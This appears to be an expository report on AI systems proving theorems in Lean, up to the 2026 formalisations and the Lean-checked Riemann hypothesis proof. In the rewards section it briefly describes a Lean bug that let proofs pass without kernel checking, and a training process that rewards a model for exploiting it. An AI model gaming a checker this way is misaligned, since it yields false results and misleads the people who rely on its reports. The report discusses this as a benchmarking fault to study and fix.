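| Other | 9.7% |

The unknown names were typically theorems that the model had invented, so looking up names would directly fix about one error in nine, although a better lemma might also prevent some of the others. If theorem proving were mostly retrieval, as Yousefzadeh and Cao suggest, one would expect a larger share. But these errors come from a prover with a lot of Lean training, working on competition problems that seldom need an obscure lemma. GPT-4 probably invented more names, and research mathematics depends much more on finding earlier results.

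### Error messages from the checker

When Lean rejects a proof, it reports each error and its location. *APOLLO* (2025) presents a system that repairs a model's proof using these reports. The model often produces a sound outline whose intermediate claims are all correct, but the short proofs of some claims fail. One would expect such failures from a model that has the mathematical idea but doesn't know enough Lean to write out every step. APOLLO finds the failing parts, turns them into separate problems, and has the model try to solve those.

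Goedel-Prover-V2 offers a cleaner comparison, because the same model can run with or without error messages. Leang and colleagues list its results for 32 attempts per problem:

| Model and test | Without error messages | With error messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 billion parameters, MiniF2F | 84.6% | 86.7% |
| 32 billion parameters, MiniF2F | 88.1% | 90.4% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, PutnamBench | 43 of 672 | 57 of 672 |

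An error message contains no mathematics beyond the proof it comments on, so these gains suggest that some of the failures, though a minority, came from mistakes in writing Lean. For the larger model, error messages fixed about a fifth of the failures on MiniF2F and about 2% on PutnamBench, which has university-level problems.

Even these figures overstate the effect of the error messages. An attempt with error messages includes two rounds of revision, so the model writes about three and a half times as much text, and writing more helps even without the messages. Pythagoras-Prover, which starts afresh after each failure, solved 48 PutnamBench problems in 32 attempts and 59 in 64. Leang and colleagues compared the two methods using roughly equal amounts of computation, including the processing of earlier text. The model solved 88 problems with fresh starts and 86 with revision. They suggest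 that revision does badly when the first attempt contains an early logical mistake, because later rounds tend to keep it.

### Rewards for accepted proofs

Reinforcement learning needs only statements to prove, since Lean can judge the answers. Leang and colleagues had their model write eight proofs for each problem. A proof earned a reward of 1 if Lean accepted it and it proved the right statement, and 0 otherwise. In the standard form of their training method, the advantage of proof number i is

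$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

where r_i is its reward, r̄ is the average reward of the eight, and s is their standard deviation. If two of the eight proofs pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each accepted proof then gets an advantage of about 1.73, and each rejected one gets −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and there is nothing to learn from. Leang and colleagues kept only the problems with between one and five successes.

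The gains over the earlier training were modest. Leang and colleagues think the quality of their training text left little room for improvement. The choice of problems may also have contributed. A problem that the model proves once in 100 attempts has only a 7.7% chance of being proved in eight, so most of the practice goes to problems it already proves more often.

The rewards are also only as reliable as the proof checker. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, describe a bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 that let the tactic `apply?` report success even though no theorem had passed the kernel. They found the bug in at least three proofs credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2. If a model happens to use such a bug during training, it gets a reward, and the next update makes it more likely to use the bug again.

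### Changed problems

High scores on MiniF2F could still reflect memory of the problems. To check this, Leang and colleagues had a language model write five variants of each test problem, for example by generalising it, stating it another way or changing its numbers. They kept the two variants that differed most from the original by embedding distance. These are the results for 32 attempts per problem on the new test, MiniF2F-ALF:

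| Prover | Original problems | Changed problems | Loss in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 88.1% | 83.6% | 4.5 |
| Pythagoras-Prover-4B | 86.1% | 83.2% | 2.9 |
| Pythagoras-Prover-32B | 89.8% | 85.0% | 4.8 |

Every prover that Leang and colleagues tested lost some accuracy on the generalised problems, but the losses were small. A prover that recited stored proofs would have lost far more. Some of the loss may have occurred because a generalised problem can be harder than the original, not because the provers relied on memory. Leang and colleagues checked that the new statements were well formed, but this doesn't guarantee that they are true.

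Pythagoras-Prover's training text included problems changed in the same way, and Leang and colleagues credit this for how little the 4-billion-parameter model lost. Their 32-billion-parameter model was also trained on such problems, yet it lost slightly more than the Goedel prover of the same size, so the benefit of this training is uncertain.

### Unfamiliar kinds of problem

Changing the subject lowered provers' scores much more. In *Lean Meets Theoretical Computer Science*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) generated problems that competition collections don't contain. In one set, the prover had to show whether a small Turing machine, with one to four states, halts. A Turing machine follows a table of rules for reading and writing symbols on a tape. With 16 attempts per problem, two provers with specialised Lean training, Goedel-Prover-SFT and Leanabell-Prover, solved none of the 200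 problems. General reasoning models solved between 27% and 49%. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a much larger specialised prover, solved the most, at 57.5%.

A model can learn to write Lean proofs of olympiad inequalities without learning to write Lean proofs in general. The scores of zero do not fit the idea that these provers already had the concepts and only needed to learn some Lean. They may have lacked the concept of a Turing machine, or their training on one type of problem may have made them worse at others. The general models had less specialised practice but probably much broader training.

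The other set mixed ordinary arithmetic with operations on binary digits. A simple example is

$$x+y=(x\oplus y)+2\,(x\wedge y)$$

where ⊕ adds each pair of digits without carrying, and ∧ marks the places where both digits are 1. For 5 and 3, which are 101 and 011 in binary, the first term is 110, or 6. The second is twice 001, or 2, and the total is 8. Zhang and colleagues generated long equations of this kind, wrote a library of lemmas sufficient to prove them, and banned the tactics that would settle them automatically. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 12%.

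Zhang and colleagues also cut the correct proofs into single steps and asked models to prove each step separately. OpenAI's o4-mini got 98.88% of the steps right but could not put together complete proofs. Occasional errors don't seem to explain this, because a model with that chance of getting each step right at the first attempt, independently of the others, would complete a 100-step proof about 32% of the time. In the single-step test, the researchers had already chosen the steps. A model writing a whole proof has to choose them itself, which takes more than knowing the rules and Lean.

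### Faulty test questions

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it doesn't check that the statement matches what its writer meant. For instance, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. The harmless-looking claim that (n − 1) + 1 = n for every natural number n is therefore false, because at n = 0 the left side is 1. Lean also defines 2/0 as 0.

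Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched for such faults in five Lean benchmarks, including MiniF2F. Counting their various editions, the benchmarks contained about 10,000 problems, many of them duplicates. Automatic checks raised 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases the program could certify the fault, for instance by finding numbers that disproved the statement. Half of the 398 came from axioms in a single collection, so the total is weak evidence of how common faults are in a typical benchmark.

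Faults in the formal statements can lower or raise provers' scores. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that had been impossible to prove, one prover went from solving none of them to solving 3, and another from none to 2. Other faults make a problem too easy. One formalisation required a proof of an inequality but left out the harder question of when the two sides are equal. Another had contradictory assumptions, from which anything can be proved. Provers scored lower when the researchers tested them on a collection whose weakened statements had been repaired.

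Faults like these could easily produce a difference of two or three points between provers, but they are too small to explain why Goedel-Prover-SFT, which Leang and colleagues list at 57.6% on MiniF2F with 32 attempts, solved none of the Turing machine problems.

### The strongest current models

By 2026, general models with good tools could solve nearly all the problems in the older tests. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a search tool for lemmas, a way to try many tactics at once, and the ability to hand parts of a proof to copies of itself. Without further training, the model proved 669 of the 672 PutnamBench problems. The best open prover in Leang and colleagues' comparison had proved 93. Ganguly and colleagues also mention recent systems that score 100% on MiniF2F.

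Many Putnam problems have published solutions in prose, so the model may have remembered some of the ideas. The system also proved all six problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, whose solutions are much less likely to have been in the model's training text.

The gap between prose and Lean has closed on PutnamBench. In the earlier comparison, o3-mini gave a correct proof in words about three times as often as in Lean. The new system missed only three problems in Lean, so no model could beat it by more than three in prose. Such comparisons can mislead, though, when the Lean problem is harder than the prose one. Yin and Gao illustrate the difficulty of Lean with the fact that a · 1 = a in a group. GPT-4o's proof in words quoted a definition that includes this fact, while the Lean version takes four steps. But the Lean exercise assumes only that 1 · a = a, so the problem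 itself is harder.

Since the older tests had become too easy, Ganguly and colleagues made a new one from computer programs. They had a model write solutions to programming problems in Rust, translated these into Lean, and generated statements about what the programs do. The proofs have to deal with details that can be ignored in ordinary mathematics. For example, adding 1 to the largest 32-bit number causes an overflow, so a proof may have to show that the program never does this. The system proved 1,054 of 2,000 statements, or 52.7%, within 30 minutes each. Some of the others may be false, since the method deliberately generates some statements that should fail.

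Overflow and loops are familiar concepts, and Fable 5 can write Lean well enough to solve almost all of PutnamBench, so the remaining difficulty seems to be length and bookkeeping. "No additional training" does not rule out a lot of Lean in the original training, since Anthropic does not publish what its models learn from.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

Theorems that people had proved in prose but not in Lean are the clearest large cases of familiar concepts that lacked formal text. One is Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete Lean version in 11 days in August 2026.

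The proof is by contradiction. A solution to the equation would produce a peculiar elliptic curve, a curve defined by a certain type of cubic equation. Wiles's method shows that this curve must correspond to a modular form, a highly symmetric function. A theorem by Ken Ribet then implies that a modular form of a very restricted type exists, but there are none.

The agents followed Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's simplified account of Wiles's proof, so they did not have to discover the argument themselves. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, they also adapted 106 files from two earlier Lean projects. People sometimes commented on priorities, but they wrote no mathematics, and the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

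Much of the rest consisted of proving deep theorems that a published proof can cite in half a sentence. The agents had to prove each one in Lean, at least in the special case they needed, along with the theory behind it. The finished proof contains 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 smaller lemmas and 13 million lines, more than five times the size of Mathlib.

Some of the steps were not in the form the agents needed, so the agents had to work out their own arguments. On the fifth day, an agent stuck on a geometric argument found an algebraic one to replace it. On the tenth, an agent took just over two hours to prove a step that the shared plan had estimated would take weeks, largely because one of its earlier proofs already contained the hard part.

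The agents also wrote false statements and had to catch them. About an hour and a half before the end, an agent realised, after another agent had objected, that a lemma it had approved was false. The argument for the lemma had cancelled a multiplication that can send different points to the same place. On a 12-hour clock, for example, doubling 1 and doubling 7 both give 2, so equal doubles don't imply equal numbers. Lean would have rejected any proof of the lemma, but those rejections wouldn't have shown that the lemma was false, and the agents might have spent days trying to prove it.

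In another passage, an agent tried to remember why the prime 5 needs special care in Wiles's argument. It partly recalled page numbers and propositions from the literature, then worked out the reason. The agent seems to have remembered the text well but imperfectly, and to have understood enough to correct its memory. The passage is only an illustration, because Claude chose most of the published excerpts and Anthropic did not verify the mathematics in them.

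The agents had the concepts and Lean, but they also needed a way to organise thousands of pieces of work. Their first attempts failed mainly because they lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The run succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a map of which theorems depend on which, stores statements separately from proofs, and describes each theorem in ordinary words so that agents can find and reuse it.

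Kevin Buzzard, who leads Imperial College London's effort to formalise the same theorem, told The Next Web (*The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*) that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. Anthropic takes a similar view, and contrasts the project with recent AI work on the Riemann hypothesis, which did produce new mathematics. In this report's terms, the 13 million lines are textual extrapolation, since the main concepts were all already in the literature.

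### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of transformations that one can combine and undo, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the classification is a complete list of them. The list contains several infinite families and 26 exceptions. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

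In a Lean community thread from November 2024, a participant expected the proof of the classification of finite simple groups to become a standard challenge for AI. The participant wrote that Fermat's Last Theorem needs a lot of machinery, while the arguments in the classification are far more elementary but too long for people to formalise. In 2026, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* announced a complete Lean version of the proof. Engineers and mathematicians at the company had directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines in 24 days.

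That is about 2,900 lines of Lean for each page of the original. A separate project led from Tsinghua University needed about 960 lines per page, according to 韩 (2026) in *China Science Daily*. By August, its system had formalised four theorems on the way to the classification, including one that had earlier taken 15 people six years to formalise. The ratios depend on how wordy the code is, but in both projects most of the formal text has no direct counterpart in the articles.

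*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, shows the detailed plan that the team first gave the agents. The plan drew on 139 papers and books and set out 108 milestones. Where those sources were right, the agents translated them and filled in details. Most of the errors found were small, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing assumptions, but Axiom counts 34 departures from the published record that were more serious.

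The most serious problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one of the main steps in the classification of finite simple groups. According to a report on the Chinese site Huxiu, a 1986 proof by Walter relied on a false closure claim, which says roughly that some operation never leads outside a given family of groups. The claim fails for PSL₂(49), a group with 58,800 elements. The repair used a new theorem, "Preservation of simple tops", which builds on work Solomon did in 1976.

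No translation of Walter's published proof could have passed Lean's check, so the agents needed something that the proof did not contain. It is less clear how much of the repair came from the AI. The Huxiu report presents the system as a discoverer, but also says that the repair involved work with Lyons and Solomon, two of the experts behind the classification. The theorem is a new result about established ideas, and probably not a new concept.

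### What this says about 2023

These results support the claim that a lack of Lean training text can stop a model from proving something it could explain. They don't show that this was GPT-4's problem, because developers gave the recent systems more than additional Lean text. They also trained them on more prose mathematics and gave them years of additional practice at long reasoning.

They also search far more than GPT-4 did in the cases that Yousefzadeh and Cao published, where it wrote a short proof and could not run it. The Fermat run used about six billion output tokens, or roughly 200,000 for each theorem in the final proof. If the finished code has about 25 tokens per line, as Mathlib does, the agents wrote some 18 tokens for every one they kept. They used the rest for planning, checking and failed attempts.

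Search with a reliable checker can turn a poor prover into a good one without teaching it anything. A model with a 5% chance of proving a theorem in one attempt has an 81% chance of at least one success in 32 independent attempts. Search might also have corrected GPT-4's worst mistake, the false rule that squaring two negative numbers keeps an inequality between them in the same direction. Lean would have rejected the false rule each time, and with enough attempts GPT-4 might have written the true one. But nobody could have told from the resulting proof alone whether GPT-4 had understood the rule or only tried the alternatives.

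## AI proofs of open problems: new text or new concepts?

An open problem has no published solution for a model to copy, unless someone published one and the people who track the problem missed it. This has happened several times with the more than one thousand problems that Paul Erdős left. The mathematician Thomas Bloom lists them on a website and marks each one as open or solved. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Weil deleted the announcement after Bloom replied that GPT-5 had found papers containing the solutions, and that "open" on the site meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution.

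Finding those papers was useful, because a paper can settle a question without mentioning Erdős or using his wording. But the mathematics in the answers was already in print.

Other cases are harder to classify. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro proved number 281 on Bloom's list with its own argument. A reader of the site then pointed out that the result also follows from two published theorems, which nobody had put together. Erdős had proved one of them with Harold Davenport in 1936.

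People now check such claims by searching the literature after the announcement, often with a language model's help. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, keeps a public table of AI contributions to Erdős problems. It lists AI solutions separately if a later search found an earlier solution. For an obscure problem, a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that no earlier solution exists, since only a few people may ever have looked for one. Finding no earlier proof of the Riemann hypothesis is much better evidence that none exists, because number theorists have been trying to prove it since 1859.

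### The Riemann hypothesis

The hypothesis concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Let ψ(X) be the sum of log p over every power of a prime p up to X. The prime powers up to 10 are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, so

$$\psi(10)=3\log 2+2\log 3+\log 5+\log 7=\log 2520\approx 7.8$$

and ψ(100) is about 94.0. The sum stays close to X. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that, for some constant C and every X from 2 upwards,

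$$|\psi(X)-X|\le C\sqrt{X}\,(\log X)^2$$

Mathematicians usually state the Riemann hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, which is 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … where that series converges and extends to other complex numbers s. Each point where the function is zero contributes a wave to the difference between ψ(X) and X. If the zero has real part β, the wave's height grows like X to the power β. The hypothesis is that β is 1/2 for every zero except the "trivial" ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The generalised version extends this claim to related series such as 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …, which separates primes that leave remainder 1 on division by 4 from primes that leave remainder 3.

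On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of both versions that he had found with the company's model Claude. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that claimed proofs appear every year and almost all are wrong. Alpöge released a four-page note and an archive of 17,374,215 lines of Lean, but no paper. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that Alpöge said this was because the written proof took up more than 250,000 pages.

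### How people checked 17 million lines

Nobody read the archive to find out whether it was right. Checkers had to read only the statement of the theorem, which was in Mathlib years before the proof:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

The second line takes any zero of the zeta function, the third leaves out the trivial zeros and the point 1, and the last says that the real part is 1/2. The point 1 is excluded because the zeta function becomes infinite there, but Lean gives every function a value everywhere. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, recounts how Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed that an early version of the statement depended on this arbitrary value. If the value had been 0, the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated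 to primes. It turned out to be about −0.98, and the current statement excludes the point anyway.

Eight days before the release, Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any AI-generated proof in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four on November 21:

| Question | What the checkers found |
| --- | --- |
| Does the formal statement mean what it should? | It is Mathlib's own statement, which experts had examined |
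| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools found an exact match |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several separately written checkers accepted it |

Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming set theory is sound. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran separate checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second kernel, written independently of Lean's, checked 1,484,729 declarations without finding an error.

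An archive this size is bound to contain some odd definitions. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) takes its title from the worry that a condition used in the proof might hold for everything and so restrict nothing. Such a condition inside the proof can't make a false theorem pass, because every later step must still follow from earlier ones. It would be a problem in the theorem's statement, but that statement uses only Mathlib's definitions.

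Readers responded very differently to a prose proof posted the same day. Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on the same hypothesis without AI. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Vakil added about eight hours later that several readers had used AI models to find problems in the draft.

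### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

The note, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a joint effort in which the human chose the direction. Alpöge writes that he had the two of them combine two quite different ideas that were present together in a simplified setting, and that he found the right situation to carry them over to. From there, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He mentions tens of surprising moves by Claude and describes one, which concerns an older method due to Sergei Stepanov.

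Stepanov's method proves a version of the Riemann hypothesis in which finite number systems replace the integers. Take a large prime q and a polynomial f, and let N be the number of remainders x from 0 to q − 1 for which f(x) is a nonzero square when one calculates with remainders on division by q. One expects N to be about q/2. To show that it can't be much larger, Stepanov constructs a second polynomial that is zero at every one of those x, and zero there many times over, as (x − 3)² is zero twice at 3. Call the number of times ℓ. A nonzero polynomial has no more zeros than its degree, counting repeats, so N times ℓ is at most the degree. The construction keeps the degree below qℓ/2 + C(ℓ² + q) for some constant C, and dividing by ℓ gives

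$$N\le \frac{q}{2}+C\left(\ell+\frac{q}{\ell}\right)$$

If q is about 10,000, the expression in brackets is about 1,010 for ℓ = 10, 200 for ℓ = 100, and 1,010 again for ℓ = 1,000. The best choice is ℓ = √q, which gives an error of the same size as the one in the Riemann hypothesis. A similar argument for non-squares shows that N can't be much smaller than q/2 either.

This is hard to carry over to ordinary primes because repeated zeros show up in a polynomial's derivatives, and whole numbers have no useful derivative. According to the note, new ideas from the simplified setting led Alpöge and Claude to theta lifts instead. A theta lift turns an automorphic form (a highly symmetric function, such as a modular form) on one group into an automorphic form on another. Applying many lifts in a row was meant to replace a zero repeated many times. Claude suggested using √X lifts for a sum over primes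 up to X, which means a million lifts for primes up to a trillion.

Alpöge expects this to astonish other mathematicians, but adds "what else could it be?" The best number of repeats in Stepanov's argument is √q, so the length looks natural once one decides that a lift should take the role of a repeat, though someone still had to believe that a chain that grows without limit would be manageable.

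It is hard to tell from this account whether Alpöge or Claude formed the new idea, or whether either did so alone. Alpöge's timeline begins on October 6, when OpenAI announced a result about a Stepanov determinant, and ends with the generalised hypothesis on November 16. The OpenAI result is probably too recent to have been in Claude's training text, so Claude would have learned of it from Alpöge or from documents in the prompt, which count as given material like the training text. The account is also the recollection of one participant, who works for the company that makes Claude.

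Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says that this result, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding it. Torres cites an earlier Quanta report that makes the same contrast with the 377 results OpenAI released in October. Most of those came from a single prompt, while Alpöge worked with Claude for months.

### From Lean back to prose

In the cases that Yousefzadeh and Cao collected in 2023, school algebra books contained the explanation, but they thought the Lean text was missing. In November 2026, the Lean text was complete, but people had to work out the explanation from it. Alpöge's note helped little, and one expert told Quanta Magazine that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization". According to Fukui, Alpöge had not mastered all the mathematics around the argument and thought it wrong to post an enormous document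 that nobody could read.

Rubinstein released a first guide, written with Claude and two other AI tools, within a day, and a 265-page second version on November 22. The guide covers only the zeta function. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over prime powers, and two estimates that it proves from published theorems. It doesn't prove the inequality, but reduces it to thirteen hypotheses in classical language and works through the simplest case in full. The second version also lists the published results that the Lean proof uses.

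On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a shorter rewrite of the Lean proof that proves the same five theorems. By the end of the month, Liu (2026) had followed Sernau's arrangement to give a full prose proof in *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. This proof relies on published results and never refers to the Lean code.

| Version | Length |
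| --- | --- |
| Alpöge's unreleased written versions | More than 250,000 pages |
| Alpöge's Lean archive, November 20 | 17.4 million lines |
| Sernau's readable Lean edition, November 25 | About 300,000 lines |
| Sernau's compact Lean edition, November 25 | About 76,000 lines |
| Liu's written proof, November | More than 550 pages |

So more than 99% of the original Lean text was unnecessary. Some of the saving will have come from removing repeated work and wordy code, but some may have come from better definitions. A definition that lets one argument replace hundreds is a good candidate for a new concept, by the standard that a concept should shorten the description of the facts it covers. Someone could look for such definitions by listing those that many of the compact edition's 794 files rely on and checking which are missing from the literature.

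People can have a complete written proof without understanding the idea behind it. Liu's version runs to 550 pages, longer than most textbooks, and a reader can check each page without seeing why the whole argument works. Talks on the proof have also begun. On December 1, the number theorist Jack Thorne explained it to hundreds of mathematicians in Cambridge, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

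### Which parts are old

Nearly every expert who has commented so far has stressed how much existing mathematics the proof uses. Tao writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that, on a first look, the proof seems to need the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, the conjectures and theorems connecting number theory with automorphic forms. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

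Liu's table of contents fits that description. The third of its six parts bounds the volume of one cell of a lattice from above, the fifth bounds a determinant from below, and the last uses these bounds to reach a conclusion about primes. The volume of a lattice cell is itself a determinant, and bounding a determinant from both sides is an old technique in number theory. Theta lifts, Selmer groups and Galois representations, which take up much of the proof between these steps, are also established subjects. The chain of growing length seems to be new, along with the ideas from the simplified setting that suggested it. That assessment could change as people study the proof, because an idea that looks new may later turn up in an old paper, as happened with Erdős problem 281.

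An AI system that has the parts of a proof and can use Lean may still not find the missing step. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, tried to prove that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A journal reviewer doubted the manuscript and recommended formalising it, and AI coding agents wrote most of the Lean. The argument was an induction on k, the number of different primes that divide the entries and leave remainder 1 on division by 4. Lean accepted the cases up to k = 2. The step to larger k needed the values of certain polynomials never to be squares, but the argument relied only on the polynomials themselves not being squares. For example, t² + 1 isn't the square of a polynomial, but its value at t = 0 is 1, which is a square. Once the claim about values was stated separately, Fukui could see that sixty pages contained no proof of it. The agents had written a lot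 of correct Lean but hadn't found the idea needed to prove that claim.

### Three results with better-understood ideas

For some other results of 2026, people can already say which method was known and what the new step was.

**Unit distances.** In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. A square grid does well because some numbers are sums of two squares in several ways. For instance, 65 is 1 + 64 and also 16 + 49, so a point well inside the grid has 16 others at distance √65. Shrinking the whole grid by a factor of √65 makes all those distances 1, and gives about 8n pairs. Larger grids with better-chosen distances give more, up to

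$$n^{1+c/\log\log n}$$

for some constant c. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement can do better by a fixed power of n. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved this by showing that, for some fixed δ above zero, there are arrangements of arbitrarily many points with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs.

The grid and the mathematical tools were already known, but nobody had used those tools to build a set of points that beats the grid by a fixed power before the model did. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, quoted in Quanta Magazine, wrote that the model had used "some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but that no human deserves credit for the solution itself. Sendhil Mullainathan also saw some small new abstractions in the solution.

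The Euler equations describe a fluid without friction. A long-standing question is whether the fluid's motion can become infinitely violent in a finite time, which mathematicians call blow-up. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had a promising way to construct examples of blow-up. They start with a slow, large-scale flow and add a small, rapidly varying ripple in one place. The slow flow amplifies the ripple exponentially until the ripple dominates, then the process repeats with a finer ripple. Each ripple barely disturbs the slower flow beneath it, which keeps the construction under control. On similar equations, the method worked only if an outside force with limited smoothness pushed the fluid.

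In September, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster made the force completely smooth, with significant help from AI. Tao (2026) called this a remarkable achievement that pushed the earlier approach further. The strategy had therefore already been published, and the new step was a degree of control that the strategy's inventors had not reached. In November, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu removed the outside force.

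**Fluids with friction.** Alpöge and Buckmaster also proved in November that the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction, allow blow-up without an outside force. Tao describes the strategy as one of the expected ones. If u(x, t) gives a fluid's velocity at place x and time t, the equations also allow any rescaled flow λu(λx, λ²t). One looks for a flow that a particular rescaling leaves unchanged, for instance

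$$u(x,t)=2\,u(2x,4t)$$

with blow-up at time 0. At time −1/4, this flow looks like the flow at time −1, but at half the width and twice the speed. At time −1/16 the speed has doubled again, and so on without limit. A computer finds an approximate flow of this kind, and a rigorous argument then shows that an exact one exists close to it. Specialists knew both halves of this plan. They had not found an approximate solution good enough for the second half to work.

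In both fluid problems, the AI-assisted work carried out a plan that people had already described. The calculations were new and the work was far more than copying, but it was less demanding than the Riemann proof, for which no widely accepted plan existed.

### Is it only recombination?

People who say that AI systems have so far only recombined known ideas can cite all of these results. Each one builds on published methods, and experts have not identified a new basic concept in any of them comparable to the derivative or the group.

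The usual reply is that nearly all human mathematics would fail the same test, including proofs widely seen as containing new ideas. Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem relied on elliptic curves, modular forms and Ribet's theorem. Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture used Ricci flow, which Richard Hamilton had introduced about twenty years earlier for problems of that kind.

The reply is right, but it only shows that AI results resemble the large majority of good theorems. It doesn't show that AI systems have introduced a tool that other people could use for decades, as Hamilton did. These results are too recent for anyone to know whether any of them contains such a tool.

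The Riemann proof doesn't fit well with the idea that the human supplies intuition and the machine supplies technique. Alpöge supplied the direction, but the model's suggestion that he found most striking was a guess about how long a chain should be, made before anyone had worked out the estimates that would justify it. People would call that intuition if a human mathematician had done it. The unit distance result fits the idea to some extent, since Gowers describes a model with a strong command of existing mathematics.

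Another common suggestion is that AI does well mainly on problems that a single example can settle. Finding a counterexample sometimes takes only a search. In 1966, a computer disproved a conjecture of Euler by finding that

$$27^5+84^5+110^5+133^5=144^5$$

and nobody needed a new concept to check it.

But whether a result is a proof or a counterexample is a poor guide to whether it contains a new concept. A counterexample can need deep ideas, as the unit-distance one did, and a proof can be a long application of standard methods.

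Some recent results could not have come from finding an example. On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP (Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). The theorem is about two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with 20 rows, each has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ terms. A well-known shortcut calculates the determinant in a few thousand steps, and the theorem is that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent. Proving this requires ruling out every possible shortcut, including those nobody has thought of.

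### Proof without understanding

In *After Math*, a response to OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes problem, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede (2026) argue that a problem is really solved only when it has both a logical proof and an intelligible one. A logical proof is a chain of valid steps that a machine can check. An intelligible proof lets people grasp why the theorem is true and use that reason elsewhere. In the past, the two mostly came together because nobody could write an enormous logical proof without first understanding the main ideas. De Toffoli and Duede argue that AI can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one.

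They also consider it at least as serious a defect when an argument conveys a grand idea but fails to establish its theorem. A Lean proof doesn't always verify the written proof it accompanies. According to Torres's summary, a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement doesn't correspond to the written one. Checking the formal proof in Lean therefore provides little evidence about the argument that people would read.

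Their requirement captures something mathematicians plainly want, but it makes "solved" depend on the date and the reader. On November 21, the Riemann hypothesis had a certified proof that no one could explain in full. A month of work by Rubinstein, Sernau, Liu and others may change whether it counts as solved without changing the theorem or the essence of the argument. Novelty doesn't depend on readers in this way. If the chain of √X lifts is a new concept, it was already one when only Claude and Alpöge had seen it. But other people need to understand the proof to tell whether it contains a new concept.

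How well mathematicians understand a proof also affects what they can do next. In early September, before the fluid results came out, Tao (2026) worried that an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could spoil it as a source of further advances. A solution would have little practical value, since engineers already simulate fluids well, but mathematicians hoped to learn from the methods they would have to invent to find one. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving people who produce a new and compelling "motivated explanation" the kind of academic credit that used to go to those who proved open problems. Fukui calls the gap between the certified proof and a full explanation an understanding debt. Three days after the certification, Sahay, Sawin and Silberman proposed a Polymath project, a collaboration open to anyone, with a readable proof as one of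 its goals.

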